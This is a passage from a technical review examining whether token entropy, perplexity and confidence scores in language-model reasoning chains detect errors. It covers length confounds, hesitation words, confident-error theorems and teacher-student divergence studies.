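where $x$ is the problem, $y_{\le t}$ are the steps so far and $z_1,\dots,z_K$ are the tokens of the reference answer. The score for a step is its information gain, $H_{t-1}-H_t$, or how much the step narrowed the distribution over answers. A good step should reduce the uncertainty and a bad one should fail to. Although the method uses the reference answer, it doesn't check whether the model considers that answer likely. A wrong step that makes the model certain of a wrong answer can also have a high information gain.

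Wei and colleagues tested four models of 3 to 30 billion parameters on the same solutions. The gains from correct and incorrect steps overlapped heavily for every model, with Cohen's $d$ between 0.06 and 0.58 and AUROC between 0.52 and 0.67. The largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, had the best result. They conclude that the gain from a single step may be too noisy to detect errors, especially with small models.

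The pattern is much clearer in averages over many solutions. In solutions that reached the right answer, $H_t$ declined at almost every step and ended low. In the others, it fell at first and then leveled off around the average position of the first mistake. Wei and colleagues stretched all solutions to a common length before averaging. The two curves also cover different problems, so some of the gap may arise because wrong solutions are more common on hard problems. Even so, leveling off near the first mistake is what one would expect if mistakes stop progress toward an answer.

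The study therefore supports a related claim about uncertainty over the answer, but it can't confirm or contradict the entropy spike that Zhu and colleagues found in the reasoning tokens. It does show that group averages can differ clearly even when individual errors are hard to detect. In the weakest of the four models, a correct step ranked above a first incorrect one only 52% of the time.

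## The case that the signal mostly reflects length and hesitation

Low confidence can correlate with wrong answers even if confidence doesn't drop at the mistake itself. On a hard problem, a model tends to write a long chain of reasoning in which it starts an approach, drops it, checks a result twice and tries something else. At each change of direction, several next words are plausible, so confidence is low. Models also make more mistakes on hard problems, so wrong chains would be longer, more hesitant and less confident on average than right ones. In that case, a confidence score might not help predict errors once the number of tokens is known.

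Comparing chains for the same question removes differences in difficulty, but one chain can still be longer than another because it contains detours. A fair test of a confidence score therefore also has to account for length.

### DeepConf's score against a count of tokens

Mallappa ran this test on DeepConf's lowest-window score, the average token confidence in a chain's lowest-confidence stretch of 2,048 tokens. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the same small model in which Zhu and colleagues found an entropy spike at first errors, generated 16 chains for each of 500 problems, 200 from the competition set MATH500 and 300 from the grade-school set GSM8K. Mallappa excluded chains that hit the limit of 8,192 tokens without answering, 17.7% of those on MATH500, because they are long and wrong by construction. The table gives the AUROC for telling correct from incorrect chains within the same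 problem.

| Score | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Chain length, shorter ranked higher | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| DeepConf's lowest-window confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| DeepConf's score with length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Counting tokens beat DeepConf's score by 0.130 on MATH500, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.257, and roughly tied with it on GSM8K. To remove the effect of length, Mallappa fitted a line that predicts a chain's score from the logarithm of its length, relative to the other chains for the same problem, and kept only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. For example, if the line predicts that doubling the length lowers the score by 0.5, a wrong chain that is twice as long as a right one and scores 0.5 lower ends up tied with it. After this step, DeepConf's score was no better than guessing. The interval on MATH500 is wide, from 0.372 to 0.607, because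 only 31 problems had both right and wrong chains, so the test could have missed a modest signal there. On GSM8K, the interval runs from 0.463 to 0.575.

Rapid fluctuations in confidence from one token to the next were slightly stronger in incorrect chains, and they remained a little informative after the effect of length was removed. With length removed, a detector trained on slow and fast fluctuations together had an AUROC of 0.601 on GSM8K but only 0.509 on MATH500. A simpler score based on the fastest fluctuations alone had an AUROC of about 0.55 on both sets, but combining it with length worked no better than using length alone.

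### Why the lowest window falls as a chain grows

DeepConf's score is the minimum across a chain's windows, so longer chains tend to score lower even when their reasoning is no worse. If each window had an independent 10% chance of falling below some level, a chain with two windows would score below it 19% of the time, and a chain with ten windows would do so 65% of the time.

A long window doesn't prevent this, because neighboring confidence values are related. If they were unrelated, averaging 2,048 of them would shrink their random scatter by a factor of $\sqrt{2048}$, or about 45, and the lowest window average would hardly differ from the rest. But Mallappa split the variation in confidence into slow and fast components and found most of it in slow drifts, which a moving average leaves in place. Similarly, monthly average temperatures smooth out single cold days but still show the winter,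 and a longer record is more likely to include a winter.

Mallappa tested this explanation within individual chains, so differences between chains can't account for the result. When the measured portion of a chain grew from its first 2,048 tokens to its first 6,144, the lowest-window score fell by 0.74 on MATH500 and 0.40 on GSM8K. Shuffling the tokens, which keeps every confidence value but removes the drift, reduced the fall to 0.15. Another control kept the strength of every slow and fast component but randomized their timing, and the score then fell by 1.10 and 0.75, respectively. Slow drift alone can therefore produce a fall at least as large as the real one, even if the reasoning doesn't break down in any particular passage.

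This explanation fits MATH500 better than GSM8K. Among correct MATH500 chains, the lowest-window score had a rank correlation of −0.50 with length, compared with −0.08 for the plain average over the chain, so most of the correlation with length came from taking the minimum. On GSM8K, most chains are shorter than one window, so there is no minimum to take. The plain average there had a correlation of −0.50 with length, which means that longer chains tended to have lower average confidence per token.

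The GSM8K result also limits what controlling for length can prove. If uncertainty makes a model hesitate, and hesitation lengthens the chain, then controlling for length also removes part of the effect of uncertainty. The audit shows that DeepConf's score adds little once the length is known, at least for this model, but uncertainty could still be one of the reasons the wrong chains were long.

### Voting and early stopping in the audit

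Mallappa also used the scores to filter votes, as DeepConf does. On MATH500, keeping between 6% and 75% of the chains gave accuracies from 89.0% to 92.0%, compared with 92.0% when all the chains voted. On GSM8K, the same filtering gave 87.7% to 93.3%, compared with 91.0%. No score helped consistently, but MATH500 had almost no room for improvement. On 92.5% of its problems, at least one of the 16 chains was right, so even perfect selection would have added only one correct answer out of 200. The equivalent ceiling on GSM8K was 98.0%.

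For early stopping, Mallappa simulated the procedure on finished chains. Four chains per problem ran to the end and set a normal level of confidence, and the other twelve stopped if their confidence fell too far below it. One version used a moving average, as DeepConf does. Another used CUSUM, a standard test for a lasting drop, which adds up the shortfall and stops the chain when the total grows too large. On MATH500, sampling fewer chains did better than either version at every token budget. With half the tokens of the full vote, it reached 90.0%, and the best stopping rule reached 88.4%. On GSM8K, all these methods scored within 0.6 points of one another when they used 40% to 70% of the full vote's tokens. One point on MATH500 is only two problems, so the safe conclusion is that monitoring confidence brought no advantage.

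Although length was the best predictor in these data, cutting every chain at a fixed number of tokens did far worse on both sets because it threw out long chains that would have added votes for the right answer.

Mallappa concedes that one model with 1.5 billion parameters on fairly easy problems can't refute results from larger models on harder ones. Fu and colleagues reported their largest gain on the harder HMMT problems, where chains are longer, which should make a minimum depend on length even more. But DeepConf's best results came from averaging confidence over a single stretch near the end of the chain. That score involves no minimum, so the slow-drift explanation doesn't apply to it. The score did no better than length in Mallappa's data, but testing a length filter on the chains from which DeepConf gained would decide the matter.

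Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, reports a broader negative result on voting. Eight open models answered 1,171 problems from five benchmarks eight times each, and Althoubi compared a plain majority vote with seven votes weighted by confidence signals. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark showed a significant gain after correction for the number of tests. The weighted votes chose the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time, and when the two differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. These methods reweighted the chains but didn't discard any, and weighting alone made almost no difference in DeepConf's own experiments either.

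### Length as a predictor in larger models

The link between length and error also appears in larger models. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) sampled 20 chains per question from four open models with 32 to 670 billion parameters. They scored the shortest, the longest and a random chain for each question, leaving out chains that never finished. The table shows average accuracy over three mathematics competitions.

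| Model | Shortest chain | Random chain | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| R1-670B | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

The shortest, longest and random chains answer the same questions, so differences in difficulty can't explain the gaps in accuracy between them. For every model, choosing the longest chain instead of a random one lowers accuracy more than choosing the shortest raises it, so an unusually long chain is stronger evidence of an error than an unusually short one is of a correct answer. On single competitions, the shortest chain was sometimes less accurate than a random one. For QwQ-32B on AIME 2025, the shortest chain scored 66.7% and a random one 72.3%.

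Hassid and colleagues turned the finding into a voting method that counts only the answers from the first three chains to finish. It beat a majority vote over all the chains for nearly every model and sample size, by about 4 points for R1-670B at a budget of 100,000 tokens per question. Like DeepConf, the method filters chains, but it doesn't use probabilities.

Length also helps tell which of many different questions a model got wrong. In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) tested six reasoning models on ten sets of questions. For one model, OpenThinker2-32B, length had an average AUROC of 0.728, with a range of 0.616 to 0.810. The probability of the whole response did slightly better, at 0.744, but that probability also partly measures length unless it is normalized.

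Difficulty could explain why length predicts errors across questions, so Devic and colleagues sorted 10,000 mathematics questions into difficulty levels, as rated by GPT-4o. Length still predicted correctness better than chance within each level, though questions in one level surely differ in difficulty too. Training could also teach a model to be long when it is wrong, because GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, divides the training signal for each response by its length, which weakens the penalty per token on long wrong answers. Devic and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a variant that lacks this division, and the average AUROC of length still rose, from 0.558 to 0.591. The gain is small, but it suggests that the bias in GRPO isn't the whole cause.

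Althoubi's data contradict Devic and colleagues' conclusion that length becomes informative only after training for reasoning. On MATH500, the average AUROC of length was 0.872 for four reasoning models and 0.878 for four non-reasoning ones, and the highest value was for Gemma-3-27B, a non-reasoning model. Althoubi attributes the disagreement to Devic and colleagues' use of mostly knowledge and multiple-choice questions, on which response length varies little. On open-ended mathematics, by Althoubi's account, length varies widely and follows difficulty. If so, much of the high AUROC comes from differences in difficulty between problems, and Mallappa's 0.715 within problems is the fairer measure of how well length predicts whether a single attempt is correct.

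### Where length stops working

Length stops being a useful predictor of correctness when the problems are too hard for the model. Hassid and colleagues split the questions into thirds by each model's success rate. On the hardest third of GPQA-Diamond, correct chains from R1-32B averaged 8,300 tokens and incorrect ones 7,800, and two other models showed the same slight reversal. For R1-670B, both averages were 17,900. Devic and colleagues likewise found that length predicts poorly where accuracy is low. A right answer to a problem that is too hard for the model may be a lucky guess, in which case there is no reason for its chain to be shorter.

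A fixed length cutoff doesn't work across problems either. On mathematics, R1-32B's wrong chains averaged 13,700 tokens on its easiest third of problems, while its correct chains averaged 14,400 on the hardest third. Any limit low enough to catch the first group would also reject much of the second.

Length also carries over poorly between kinds of question. In Althoubi's data, its AUROC was 0.757 to 0.965 for open-ended mathematics but only 0.521 to 0.798 for multiple-choice questions. On benchmarks other than MATH500, length's AUROC fell by 0.079 to 0.220 in all eight models, more than that of almost any other signal. The abstract of *SELFDOUBT*, a method for judging chains by their wording, describes length as inconsistent across models.

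Individual correct and incorrect chains overlap even where their averages differ clearly. *U-Space* (2026) compares three models on four benchmarks and finds that incorrect chains are longer on all four, with median lengths 1.33 to 4.79 times those of correct chains, but concludes that length is not enough to decide whether a single chain is correct. A second experiment in *U-Space* lengthened chains without changing the question or answer or adding information that should affect the model's certainty. Some uncertainty estimates then rose while others fell, depending on how they combined values across tokens. Mallappa likewise found that the choice between an average and a minimum can create a dependence on length.

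### What happens at "Wait"

If long chains are less confident because they contain more hesitation, confidence should drop where the model hesitates. Mallappa located words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which tend to appear when a model revisits its work, and averaged the confidence around them. At these words, confidence was about 1.3 standard deviations below the chain's average on MATH500 and 1.0 below on GSM8K, and it took about 50 tokens to recover. The drop had the same shape in correct and incorrect chains.

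Correct and incorrect chains differed only in how often these words appeared. On MATH500, incorrect chains had 6.7 per thousand tokens and correct chains had 5.8. On GSM8K, the rates were 7.7 and 6.9. In equal amounts of text from correct and incorrect MATH500 chains, about 54% of the drops would therefore come from the incorrect ones, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Drops are also common in correct chains, where 5.8 drops per thousand tokens, each lasting 50 tokens, could cover more than a quarter of the text.

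Studies disagree about whether hesitation adds anything to length. Althoubi counted hedging words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" in Qwen3-8B's answers on MATH500. The raw count predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.807, but this fell to 0.474 once length was removed, so the count had predicted errors mainly because longer answers contain more of every word. Hassid and colleagues compared chains of similar length and still found less backtracking in correct ones in almost all cases; the exception was R1-670B on mathematics. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) reports a regression that controls for length and for the individual task. Wrong attempts had more hedging per thousand characters on one of two task sets, but the density of self-corrections didn't differ reliably on either. Hesitation therefore adds at most a weak signal beyond length, and hedging may contribute more to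 it than self-corrections do.

### High-entropy tokens as branching points

"Wait" is one of a larger group of words at which models are uncertain. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) computed the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote on AIME problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01 nats, so the next token was almost certain. Only a fifth exceeded 0.672 nats, close to the 0.693 of an even choice between two options. The words with the highest average entropy included some that connect one part of an argument to the next, such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "because", and some that introduce an assumption, such as "suppose" and "assume". Word endings, pieces of code and parts of mathematical expressions had the lowest.

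Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens forks, because a different choice there can change the course of the reasoning. They varied the sampling temperature separately for tokens above and below the 0.672 entropy threshold. Lowering the temperature at the forks reduced accuracy, and by more than lowering it at the other tokens did. If high entropy mainly marked upcoming errors, this change should have helped, because a lower temperature favors the likeliest option. Moderately raising the temperature at the forks improved accuracy, while raising it at the other tokens could produce nonsense. The experiment used one model and 60 problems, but it suggests that some uncertainty at the forks is necessary for finding a solution.

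Forks are also too common to mark errors. If a fifth of the tokens in Mallappa's MATH500 chains were forks, a chain of average length (3,761 tokens) would have about 750. Zhu and colleagues found that wrong chains often contain a single invalid segment, so even if every error began at a fork, nearly all forks would be harmless.

The number of forks in a chain mostly tracks its length. Devic and colleagues counted how often the 50 highest-entropy tokens occurred in each response. This count had a median correlation above 0.8 with length and about the same AUROC as length. Counting a single word did almost as well. For OpenThinker2-32B, the best word was "maybe" on seven of the ten question sets, although choosing the best word after seeing the results inflates its score.

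The main finding of *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) is harder to attribute to length. Yu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models with six variants of reinforcement learning, and in all twelve results the average token entropy was higher in failed chains than in successful ones. In ten of the twelve, the difference remained clear when they compared chains for the same questions. An average doesn't automatically rise with length, as the depth of a minimum does, but it does depend on the mix of tokens. Suppose forks have an entropy of 1 and all other tokens 0.05. A chain with 20% forks then averages 0.240 and one with 22% averages 0.259, although the forks are equally uncertain in both. Yu and colleagues warn that average entropy mixes reasoning tokens with formatting tokens and with effects of length. Their result could therefore be explained by more frequent hesitation in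 failed chains or by real uncertainty at the errors.

### The perplexity plot in *OPERA*

*OPERA* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a training method for creative writing that uses perplexity as a reward, plots perplexity along very long reasoning chains. The plot uses a sliding window of 25 tokens and marks a point only when the text contains a word such as "but" or "wait" and the local perplexity is more than 1.15 times the overall median. The median stays low and steady. Most marked points fall in the first 2,500 tokens, with a few isolated ones near tokens 10,000 and 13,000. Jiang and colleagues interpret the isolated points as places where the model identified a possible error and tried to correct its course.

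The plot has no labels for correct and incorrect steps, so it can't confirm that interpretation. The marking rule also creates much of the pattern. It marks only points with a reflection word, and one such word can produce the high perplexity by itself. In a window of 25 tokens, a single token with a probability of about 3% raises the perplexity by roughly 15% if the others are typical. The marked points may be the same brief drops in confidence that Mallappa found in both correct and incorrect chains.

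Jiang and colleagues also note that perplexity varies more after about 12,500 tokens, which they attribute to uncertainty that accumulates in very long chains. If the plot combines many chains, the extra variation may simply reflect a smaller sample, because few chains get that far.

### An error, a choice or a correction

Most spikes in uncertainty seem to occur where the model chooses how to continue its reasoning. They appear at words that open a new line of thought, they are frequent in correct chains, and accuracy falls when the sampler suppresses them. The spike that Zhu and colleagues found at the first error in a chain is compatible with this, since the model can also go wrong when it makes such a choice. An error makes a spike somewhat more likely, but a spike alone is weak evidence of an error.

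Some spikes in uncertainty occur when a model begins to correct a mistake, and these can mislead anyone who uses spikes to locate the mistake. Suppose a model writes "7 × 6 = 48" with high confidence, continues for two lines, and then writes "Wait" and changes 48 to 42. Its confidence drops at "Wait", so a detector that looks for such drops would flag the correction and miss the error. If the model had computed 42 in the first place and written "Wait" only to check it, the drop could look the same.

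The text after the spike may be more informative than the spike itself. *SELFDOUBT* builds on this idea with a ratio that measures whether explicit self-checking offsets the doubt a chain expresses. This ratio can separate doubt that leads to a check from doubt left unresolved, but only if the chain expresses doubt. In the example, the probabilities did not indicate the mistake at "48", and without the later "Wait" they would not have indicated it at all.

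## The case that many errors leave perplexity low

Models learn mostly from competent text, so the tokens they give a high probability are usually right. But a token can be both expected and wrong, either because the mistake is common in the training text or because the token follows correctly from an earlier mistake in the chain of reasoning. In both cases, the model can write something false while giving every word a probability close to 1.

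This view is compatible with the rise in average entropy that Zhu and colleagues reported at first errors, because the average can rise even if many individual errors show no rise. The disagreement is about how many such errors there are.

### Three invented examples

The probabilities in the following illustrations are made up. In one problem, a shop has 7 boxes of 24 pens, and half the pens are blue. The model writes "24 × 7 = 158", although the product is 168. It was unsure at this step, with a probability of 0.80 for "168" and 0.15 for "158", and the random draw picked "158". On the next line, it halves its result and writes "158 / 2 = 79".

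In another problem, a car drives to a town at 40 km/h and returns by the same road at 60 km/h. The model writes "The average speed is 50 km/h", which is a common misconception. The car spends more time at the lower speed, so the average is lower, at 48 km/h. If the town is 120 km away, for example, the car takes 3 hours to get there and 2 hours to return, covering 240 km in 5 hours.

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that each line has six tokens.

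| Line | Token probabilities | Perplexity of the line |
|---|---|---|
| 24 × 7 = 158. | 0.98, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.15, 0.98 | 1.39 |
| 158 / 2 = 79. | 0.97, 0.98, 0.99, 0.99, 0.98, 0.99 | 1.02 |
| The average speed is 50 km/h | 0.97, 0.98, 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.99 | 1.02 |

Only the multiplication slip raises perplexity. The perplexity of that line would have been 1.05 if the model had written "168". The slip fits the argument that errors occur where the model is uncertain, and someone monitoring the probabilities could have flagged it.

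The count of 79 blue pens is also wrong, since the right count is 84. But 79 is the correct result of halving 158, so the model is likely to produce it with low uncertainty.

The line about average speed contains an error of its own, and its perplexity is just as low. Suppose the model gives "48", the correct answer, a probability of 0.03 in that position. If the model had sampled "48", the line's perplexity would have been 1.82, so the correct answer would have looked more suspicious than the wrong one. Sampling more chains doesn't help. Out of 100 chains, about 95 would answer 50 and three would answer 48, and a filter based on surprisal would tend to discard those three first.

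Current models probably get this puzzle right because so many textbooks explain it, but it illustrates the problem with any misconception that is more common in the training text than its correction.

### A model that copies confidently must fail somewhere

Veličković and colleagues proved that confident errors are unavoidable in one simple task. A model receives a string of 0s and 1s followed by a stop symbol and has to copy the string. The proof covers decoder-only Transformers, the design behind most current language models, if their position embeddings are "compact" in a technical sense. Position embeddings encode where each token is in the text, and most widely used kinds meet this condition. The proof also assumes greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable bit.

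Suppose there is an infinite string $\alpha$ such that the model correctly copies the first $N$ bits of it for every $N$, and always gives the right bit a probability of at least $1-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is less than one half. Then for any $\varepsilon > 0$ and every large enough $N$, there is another string $\beta_N$ of $N$ bits that the model copies wrongly, although

$$\text{log-perplexity}(\beta_N) < -\ln(1-\gamma) + \varepsilon.$$

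Log-perplexity is the average surprisal, so 0 means complete certainty. If the model copies $\alpha$ with complete certainty, $\gamma$ is 0, and the log-perplexity of the failed copies approaches 0 as the strings get longer.

The proof depends on a continuity theorem that Pasten and colleagues published in 2025. Under this theorem, if two inputs have the same length, end in the same symbol, and differ in a small enough share of their positions, the model's next-token probabilities after them are nearly identical. Flipping one bit of a very long string changes only a tiny share of it. So if $\beta$ is $\alpha$ with one bit flipped, the model's probabilities after reading $\beta$ still favor the bits of $\alpha$, and the model writes $\alpha$ again, getting the flipped bit wrong.

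That single error hardly changes the average over a long string. Suppose the string has 1,000 bits and the model gives a probability of 0.99 to every bit it writes, including the wrong one, and 0.01 to the alternative. The perplexity on the correct bits, which the theorem uses, is then 1.015, compared with 1.010 for a perfect copy. The perplexity on the model's own output is 1.010 in both cases.

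Random sampling complicates the result because a model with a probability of 0.99 on each correct bit would make about ten slips in 1,000 bits, even when copying $\alpha$. Veličković and colleagues show that the argument still holds if the expected number of slips, at most $N\gamma$, is far below 1 and the string is long enough for the two sets of probabilities to be almost the same. The model will then most likely write $\alpha$ when it should write $\beta$.

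### The copying test and its relevance to reasoning

To test the theorem, Veličković and colleagues used a string of zeros as $\alpha$ and the same string with a final 1 as $\beta$. They trained a small Transformer to copy strings of up to 16 bits and prompted Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, to copy the strings. As the strings got longer, each model's output probabilities for the two inputs converged. The probability of continuing the zeros stayed high at most lengths, while the probability of copying the string with the final 1 collapsed. The log-perplexities of the two strings also grew closer.

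The results for Gemma are noisy, but the overall trends still match the theory. The model sometimes predicted a line break or the end of its reply too early, which the researchers attribute largely to its poor counting.

The theorem guarantees at least one failure for every sufficiently large input length. It doesn't establish how many strings fail or whether anyone would give a model such a string. The closest counterpart in reasoning may be a model confidently writing the familiar solution to a famous puzzle in which one condition has been changed. This is only an analogy, because the continuity theorem requires the changed share of the input to be very small, and one word in a fifty-word puzzle is 2% of it. Models do respond to changes of that size.

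The theorem is therefore best read as refuting the general claim that a confident Transformer must be right, or that its perplexity will always rise when it is wrong. Only measurements can show how often Transformers make errors at low perplexity in real reasoning chains.

### Accuracy, confidence and log-perplexity

Perplexity can also rank a more accurate model below a less accurate one, even when each answer is a single token and there is no long text to average over. The table applies the formula that Veličković and colleagues use for two-way questions to three models, each equally confident in all its answers.

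| Accuracy | Confidence | Log-perplexity on the answer key | Log-perplexity of the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.90 | 0.545 | 0.105 |
| 85% | 0.99 | 0.699 | 0.010 |
| 50% | 0.99 | 2.308 | 0.010 |

The model with 85% accuracy scores worse on the answer key than the one with 80%. It makes fewer errors, but each adds 4.6 to its loss instead of 2.3. At a confidence of 0.99, it would need 88.4% accuracy to match the other model's score. Accuracy does not affect the last column.

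The formula assumes that a model is equally confident about everything, which no real model is. To see what happens without that assumption, Veličković and colleagues trained a Transformer to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. They saved a copy of the model every 100 training steps and compared the copies' log-perplexity with their F1 score, a measure of how well they answered. On strings of up to 16 bits, the lengths used in training, the two had a correlation of −0.94, so lower perplexity went with better answers. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive. The copy with the highest F1 score there had one of the highest perplexities, because it was very confident and its errors therefore added a lot to its perplexity.

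This experiment shows that perplexity can track correctness closely on familiar inputs and stop doing so on unfamiliar ones. A perplexity threshold tuned on ordinary problems could therefore fail on unusual ones. But the experiment compares different versions of a model on an answer key, so it doesn't measure how well perplexity separates right from wrong chains written by one model.

### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

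*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) and *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) estimate how common confident errors are on factual questions that a model can answer correctly but sometimes gets wrong. They leave out cases where the model never learned the right answer or learned a wrong one, such as the misconception about average speed, so the total number of confident errors should be higher.

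*HACK* counted a model as knowing an answer if all six of its attempts at the question matched the reference answer exactly. One attempt used greedy decoding and five used random sampling, each with three sample questions and answers in the prompt. The three main models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, met this standard for about two-thirds of TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and about 31% to 35% of a second set, Natural Questions.

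The researchers then asked the known questions again with different prompts. Some included an instruction to be accurate, some resembled a user's request for help, and others described a struggling student and contained spelling mistakes. Between 4% and 14% of the answers were now wrong, depending on the model, prompt and question set. For example, Llama-3.1-8B had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it named the Arctic fox after being instructed to be truthful.

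Six matching answers are only indirect evidence of knowledge, so Simhi and colleagues also tested the model with steering, which changes its internal activations in the direction that separates correct answers from wrong ones. Steering adds no facts, so it should help mainly where the model already has the right answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions and 5% to 7% on unknown ones. This supports the distinction between the two groups, although most errors in both remained.

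Both studies measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, that token's lead in probability over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy, which measures how widely the meanings of several sampled answers vary. For each measure, the researchers chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones in a sample with equal numbers of both. An error counted as confident if it fell on the certain side of the threshold.

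In *HACK*, 9% to 43% of the errors on known questions were confident by this standard. With the realistic prompts, Mistral-7B gave wrong answers to about 9% of the Natural Questions items it knew. About 40% of those errors had a high first-token probability, so confident errors made up roughly 4% of all its answers to the items it knew.

The threshold for calling an error confident can be low. In one setting of *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, about 20% of Mistral-7B's errors had a probability above 0.5, which is hardly a sign of certainty. The version trained further to follow instructions provides better evidence, because about 20% of its errors had a probability of 0.9 or higher.

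These cases could be random noise, because any threshold between two overlapping groups will leave some errors on the wrong side. To check, Simhi and colleagues compared the confident errors that different prompts produced. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, 40.6% of the errors that were confident under at least one of two prompts were confident under both, compared with 13.6% for random selections of errors of the same size. The other models showed the same pattern, so some questions seem to produce confident errors however the prompt is worded.

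None of these tests involved a chain of reasoning. In *HACK*, the answers used to establish knowledge had at most five tokens, and the simpler certainty measures used only the first token of an answer. A model that reasons at length has more chances to recall the right fact but also more chances to make a mistake, so the percentages can't be applied to steps in a chain.

### Correct deductions from a false value

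In a reasoning chain, one error can make many later lines false without making them illogical. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example. A hunter kills 10 wolves and 15 cougars one night. The next day, he kills three fewer cougars than the night before and three times as many wolves as cougars. The model should multiply the 12 cougars by 3 to get 36 wolves, but it writes "3 × 3 = 9". It then correctly computes 12 cougars, adds 9 and 12 to get 21, and adds the 25 animals from the first night to get 46. The right total is 73, but the model did the last two additions correctly.

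*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) examined whether models report less confidence once their reasoning has gone wrong. Four open models solved grade-school and competition problems. After each step, they wrote down how confident they were that the step was right and that everything so far was right. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, identified the first wrong step in each chain without seeing the reported confidence. In a separate test on chains with known errors, it located the first error exactly in 85 of 100 cases.

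Theron kept only problems that a model solved on some attempts and failed on others, which left 2,017 chains with errors.

| Model | Stated confidence in the first wrong step | Confidence in the chain fell by 10 points or more at the first wrong step | The same fall at a correct step in the same position | AUROC for confidence in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.3% | 1.6% | 1.4% | 0.537 |
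| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.6% | 8.7% | 4.1% | 0.561 |
| Mistral-7B | 99.3% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.525 |
| Phi-4 | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.500 |

The AUROC compares steps before the first error with the erroneous step and everything after it. The second group always comes later in the chain, so step number alone gives an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.74. Theron therefore compared only steps at the same position in the chain, and the models' stated confidence was then nearly useless for telling the two groups apart.

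Theron points out that high confidence in an individual later step can be justified, since the step may be a valid deduction from a false value. For example, 9 + 12 is 21 even if an earlier error produced the 9 or the 12. But confidence in the whole chain should have dropped at the first error and stayed low. This reasoning also doesn't justify high confidence in the first wrong step, where stated confidence was above 95% for all four models.

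However, stated confidence is a different measure from token probability. A model may be uncertain about a number and still write "95%" after it, perhaps because it writes the same figure each time. Theron lists a comparison with token probabilities as future work. The results can't show that perplexity stayed low at the errors, and they are compatible with the entropy spike that Zhu and colleagues found. All four models had fewer than 15 billion parameters, and none had the reinforcement learning that produces long chains with many self-corrections.

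A second experiment shows how strongly earlier text affects what a model writes next. Theron cut the chains off right after the first wrong step and let the models continue. Only 3.0% of Phi-4's continuations reached the right answer, although Phi-4 had solved all of these problems on other attempts. When Theron changed the confidence stated after the wrong step, the share was 24.5% with confidence set to 10% and 2.0% with it set to 95%. For the other three models, the share was 4 to 10 points higher at 10% confidence than at 95%.

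Phi-4 could therefore repair some of these chains, but it rarely did so when the text presented the wrong step as sound. The experiment doesn't show that the model could recognize the error, because the same 10% figure also reduced its success rate after a correct step, from 93.8% to 75.7%. The model seems to respond to doubt in the text whether or not the doubt is justified.

### Where a stronger model disagrees

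Another way to look for confident errors is to compare a model with a stronger one, token by token. This comparison is part of a training method called on-policy distillation, in which a small "student" model writes a chain and a larger "teacher" computes its own probabilities at every position. The usual measure of their disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D = \sum_j p_S(j)\,\ln\frac{p_S(j)}{p_T(j)},$$

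where $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for each possible token. It is 0 when they agree completely.

Suppose a student gives "50" a probability of 0.99 and "48" a probability of 0.01 in the problem about average speed, while the teacher gives them 0.05 and 0.95. The student's entropy is 0.056, and the divergence is 2.91. If the teacher had the same probabilities as the student, the divergence would be 0 but the entropy would still be 0.056, so the student's probabilities alone can't distinguish the two cases.

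In the blog post *Beyond the Fork*, Cui (2025) examined more than 300,000 tokens that Qwen2.5-3B wrote on the hardest MATH500 problems, with Qwen3-8B as the teacher. Many tokens had near-zero entropy but high divergence between the two models. These tokens, which Cui calls "silent errors", were more common in chains with wrong answers.

The name is too strong, because many of these tokens are formatting. When Cui ranked tokens by divergence divided by entropy, line breaks and the brackets that open a formula were among the highest. Words such as "To" and "First" also ranked high. Cui interprets these words as premature commitments to an approach, but the two models may just begin their solutions differently. Dividing by entropy also inflates the score wherever the student is nearly certain, even if the disagreement is harmless. The higher rate in wrong chains suggests that some of the tokens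 matter, but Cui doesn't compare right and wrong chains for the same problem.

Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *TIP*, measured the same kind of disagreement on mathematics problems, with three pairs of models, and on planning tasks. Tokens with low student entropy and high divergence made up 3% to 15% of all tokens. Another 40% to 47% had low entropy and low divergence, so the teacher disagreed with only a minority of the student's confident tokens. About half of all tokens fell into these two low-entropy groups, so "confident" here means roughly the more certain half.

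Students can learn from these disagreements. Xu and colleagues trained students only on tokens with low entropy and high divergence, fewer than 10% of the total, and nearly matched the results of training on all tokens. *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that a student kept improving when trained only on tokens it had written with high confidence, which suggests that some of those tokens needed correcting. Standard distillation corrects such tokens only slightly, because its corrections shrink as the student's confidence grows.

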